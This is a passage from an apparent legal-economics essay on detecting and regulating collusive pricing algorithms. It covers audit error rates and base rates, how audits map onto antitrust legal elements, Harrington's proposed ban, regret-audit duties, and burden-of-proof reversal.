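Giving the defence access to a deviation test is awkward because the test also uses the competitor's policy, which the firm could exploit if it saw it. Courts already handle secret cost data by showing it only to outside lawyers and economists, who promise not to share it with their client. The same arrangement would work here, but it would make the defence more expensive because the firm's own engineers, who know its software best, could not examine the competitor's policy.

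### How often a flag is right

Suppose an authority audits 1,000 pricing algorithms, of which 50 are collusive. Its test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it therefore flags 40 collusive algorithms and 47.5 competitive ones. A flagged algorithm has about a 46% chance of being collusive (40 out of 87.5), which falls short of "more likely than not".

In this example, a flagged algorithm has a 54% chance of being innocent, because competitive algorithms are so much more common than collusive ones. A lawyer might mistake the test's 5% false-alarm rate for this chance. The odds that an algorithm is collusive are 1 to 19 before the test. The test flags 80% of collusive algorithms and 5% of competitive ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 80/5, or 16, to give 16 to 19.

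The share of collusive algorithms among those audited, known as the base rate, makes a great difference:

| Base rate | Flag is right, one test | Flag is right, two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

With these error rates, a single flag is more likely right than wrong once the base rate exceeds about 6%. If an authority raised the base rate by auditing only markets with suspicious prices, it couldn't also present those prices to the court as separate confirmation of the flag.

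A second test with the same error rates would flag 32 of the 40 collusive algorithms again, but only about 2 of the 48 competitive ones, so about 93% of the algorithms flagged twice would be collusive. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent, so that a competitive algorithm that fails the first test is no more likely than other competitive algorithms to fail the second.

Two audits of the same firm will rarely meet that condition. The regret audit and a check on whether price cuts are profitable both depend on an estimate of the firm's cost. If the true cost is higher than the estimate, an honest firm will seem to be passing up profitable price cuts in both audits. Repeating one test with new random seeds helps even less, because it removes only random errors.

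If the second test also flagged half of the algorithms that the first had wrongly flagged, and still caught 80% of the collusive ones, an algorithm that failed both tests would be collusive only 57% of the time. If it flagged about two thirds of the wrongly flagged algorithms, that would fall to about half the time. An authority could reduce this overlap by choosing tests that need different information. A strategy graph, for instance, requires no estimate of cost or demand. The authority should also run both tests on the same set of algorithms known to be competitive and count how many fail both.

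The error rates are estimates too. If auditors tried the test on 100 competitive algorithms and flagged five, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. In the example, a flag would be right between 27% and 72% of the time. With 1,000 competitive algorithms and 50 flags, that second range narrows to between 39% and 53%. Most of these algorithms would have to come from laboratories, where researchers know how they were trained, and a defendant could fairly object that its own software is different.

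### Which audit fits which legal element

Even a flag that was always right would show only that an algorithm is collusive, which few laws prohibit. The useful audit depends on what the authority has to prove:

| Legal route | Most useful audit | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1, per se rule | Tracing private data; reading prompts and messages | That competitors knowingly joined a common scheme |
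| Sherman Act, Section 1, rule of reason | The same, plus a simulation of prices without the coordination | The agreement, and harm in a defined market |
| Sherman Act, criminal case | Reading prompts and messages | Knowing participation, beyond reasonable doubt |
| California AB 325, coercion rule | Reading settings and override logs | That the pressure amounted to coercion |
| New York rent-software law | Tracing landlords' data through the code | The landlord's knowledge or recklessness |
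| EU Article 101 | Tracing data and checking who saw which message; a simulation if the case rests on effects | Concertation between the firms |
| EU Article 102, collective dominance | Deviation test and search for a profitable plan | The other conditions of joint dominance, and an abuse |

The accuracy an audit needs also depends on how the authority uses the result. A flag that is right 46% of the time is a good reason to open a case, since it raises the chance of finding a collusive algorithm from one in 20 to almost one in two. A competitive firm that is wrongly flagged faces an investigation, which can be expensive but isn't a conviction.

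Data tracing supports an inference of agreement much more strongly than a test of behaviour does. If a competitor's unpublished occupancy changes a hotel's recommended price, the firms have a channel between them that independent learning doesn't explain. A regret audit could at best contribute a plus factor. The evidence can also help a defendant, as the source code did in Yardi's case.

Simulation is best suited to proving effect. Once other evidence has established coordination, the authority has to estimate what prices would have been without it. It could retrain the software without competitors' private data, run it in the same simulated market, and compare the prices. If prices fell from 1.78 to 1.47, the overcharge would be 0.31 per unit sold. The estimate would still depend on the demand model, but courts already accept such comparisons in ordinary cartel cases, where economists cannot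 rerun the pricing decisions.

An authority checking a remedy has the easiest job, because a settlement can specify the test, the pass mark and the logs before any dispute arises. If RealPage's settlement had provided for it, for example, the monitor could have run a deviation test every few months, and a failure could simply have led to questions and a second test.

### Prohibiting the algorithm

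If courts can't find an agreement on the basis of a collusive algorithm, lawmakers could prohibit the algorithm. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, starts with two competing booksellers whose managers each install a learning program without knowing that the other has done the same. Prices eventually rise, which pleases both managers, but neither understands why prices rose. Harrington concludes that the managers have broken no American law, since they acted independently and there was no meeting of minds.

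Harrington defines collusion as using reward-punishment strategies, whatever the managers intended. He thinks courts ask for evidence of communication because they can't observe such strategies in managers' heads. If two petrol stations raise prices together, for example, one may have invited the other to collude, or both may have paid more for fuel.

Harrington argues that convicting firms on economic evidence alone would lead competing firms to change their behaviour to avoid looking guilty, for instance by delaying a price cut because a rival had just made one. He argues that it would also weaken deterrence, because a firm has less reason to avoid collusion if it may be punished even when it competes, and no reason if courts decide at random.

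Harrington would prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, because an authority can read or test an algorithm's strategy. He admits it is an open question whether this is practical, and he proposes research to find out which properties to prohibit.

His own argument about deterrence can be used to judge the tests. In the example above, a collusive firm faces an 80% chance of a flag and a competitive firm 5%, a difference of 75 percentage points. Requiring two independent flags lowers the chances to 64% and 0.25%. The difference shrinks only to about 64 points, while the number of competitive firms wrongly condemned falls from about 48 to 2. The second flag is therefore worth requiring if the tests are independent.

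Harrington's first kind of harm is harder to avoid. If the law penalised sharp price cuts made in response to a rival's cut, a competitive seller might respond more timidly, and buyers would lose some of the competition the law is meant to protect. The authority could limit the damage by prohibiting only responses well beyond those of an ordinary competitor, and only where prices were already high. But it would then need estimates of demand and cost, which a simple ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

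### A duty to pass an audit

Hartline and colleagues would instead make it illegal for a firm to fail an audit of its price records. They call this a per se rule because the authority would not have to measure harm in each market. They argue that sellers can comply because algorithms that pass are available, so outlawing the rest would not damage the market. San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting is also a per se rule, but they consider it too broad because it excludes algorithms that would increase competition.

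They classify other proposals in the same way. A law could require every firm to submit a formal proof that its software meets a specification, or to pass a standard set of test cases. Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose that sellers attach a monitoring program to their pricing algorithm, so that the combination has low regret. An authority works under something closer to the rule of reason when it reads the source code, designs tests around a particular market, or investigates a firm's plausible costs for the regret audit.

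The two offences would catch different firms:

| Seller | Harrington's ban | Duty to pass a regret audit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps prices high and punishes price cuts | Unlawful | Fails |
| Keeps prices high because it learned badly | Lawful | Fails |
| Draws high prices at random and never reacts to rivals | Lawful | Fails |
| New shop that charges low prices to win regular customers | Lawful | May fail |

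A regret rule covers more of the ways buyers end up overpaying, but it also makes poor pricing an offence. Harrington's ban fits the ordinary idea of collusion better.

The duty to pass also has ongoing costs for sellers. In the two-seller example used to explain the regret audit, an honest seller that tried each price 1% of the time would lose about 8% of its competitive profit. Trying prices less often would reduce this loss but require a longer record. A small shop may never sell enough to pass, so lawmakers would probably have to exempt sellers below a certain size.

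### Reversing the burden of proof

The regret audit already puts much of the burden of proof on the seller, because a seller with too little evidence fails. Lawmakers could reverse the burden explicitly. Once an authority had shown, for example, unusually high prices and a failed test, the seller would have to prove that its algorithm was competitive.

Competition law already uses milder presumptions, such as the one against the travel agencies in Eturas. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets courts presume that a product was defective if the maker doesn't disclose relevant evidence. It would be easy to justify a similar presumption against a firm that had deleted its old pricing policy or refused to supply it, because the firm could avoid the presumption by keeping the policy and handing it over.

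A general reversal of the burden of proof is riskier. Requiring all 1,000 firms in the example to prove their innocence would place that burden on 950 competitive firms, compared with about 48 if only flagged firms had to do so. Suppose nine in ten of those 48 could clear themselves, as could a quarter of the 40 flagged collusive firms. The authority would then condemn 30 collusive firms and about five competitive ones, so 86% of the firms it condemned would be collusive. But a competitive firm may find it hard to clear itself, since it can't obtain its rival's policy and may not understand software that it rents.

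### The same conduct by a manager

All these proposals would forbid a program from doing what a manager may lawfully do. Stricter rules for software might push firms to set prices by hand again, or to have an employee enter the prices the program suggests. A ban would therefore have to cover recommendations, as the California and New York laws do.

Some lawyers see no need for a new offence, because programmers can write software that obeys the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that this would only mean forbidding programs to exchange messages, which the law already forbids managers to do. The programs could still coordinate through their prices.

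Harrington responds to the concern about unequal treatment by arguing that courts tolerate tacit collusion between managers because they can't reliably identify it, a reason that no longer applies when the strategy is in a file. Breyer's doubt that a court could devise a workable order also applies less to software. But there is still little evidence that auditors can reliably identify the strategy, given how much experts disagree about a table with 225 rows.

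The firm may also have had no way of knowing that its algorithm would fail, which would make a cartel-sized fine hard to defend. Lawmakers could limit the first finding to an order to replace or retrain the software, and reserve fines for firms that ignore the order. The FTC already works roughly this way under Section 5, where it generally can't fine a company for a first violation, although the 1984 petrol-additive ruling makes it doubtful that Section 5 covers such algorithms. In the example with one test, the 48 competitive firms wrongly flagged would then face only an order to replace or retrain software they had chosen in good faith, though that could still be expensive for a small shop.
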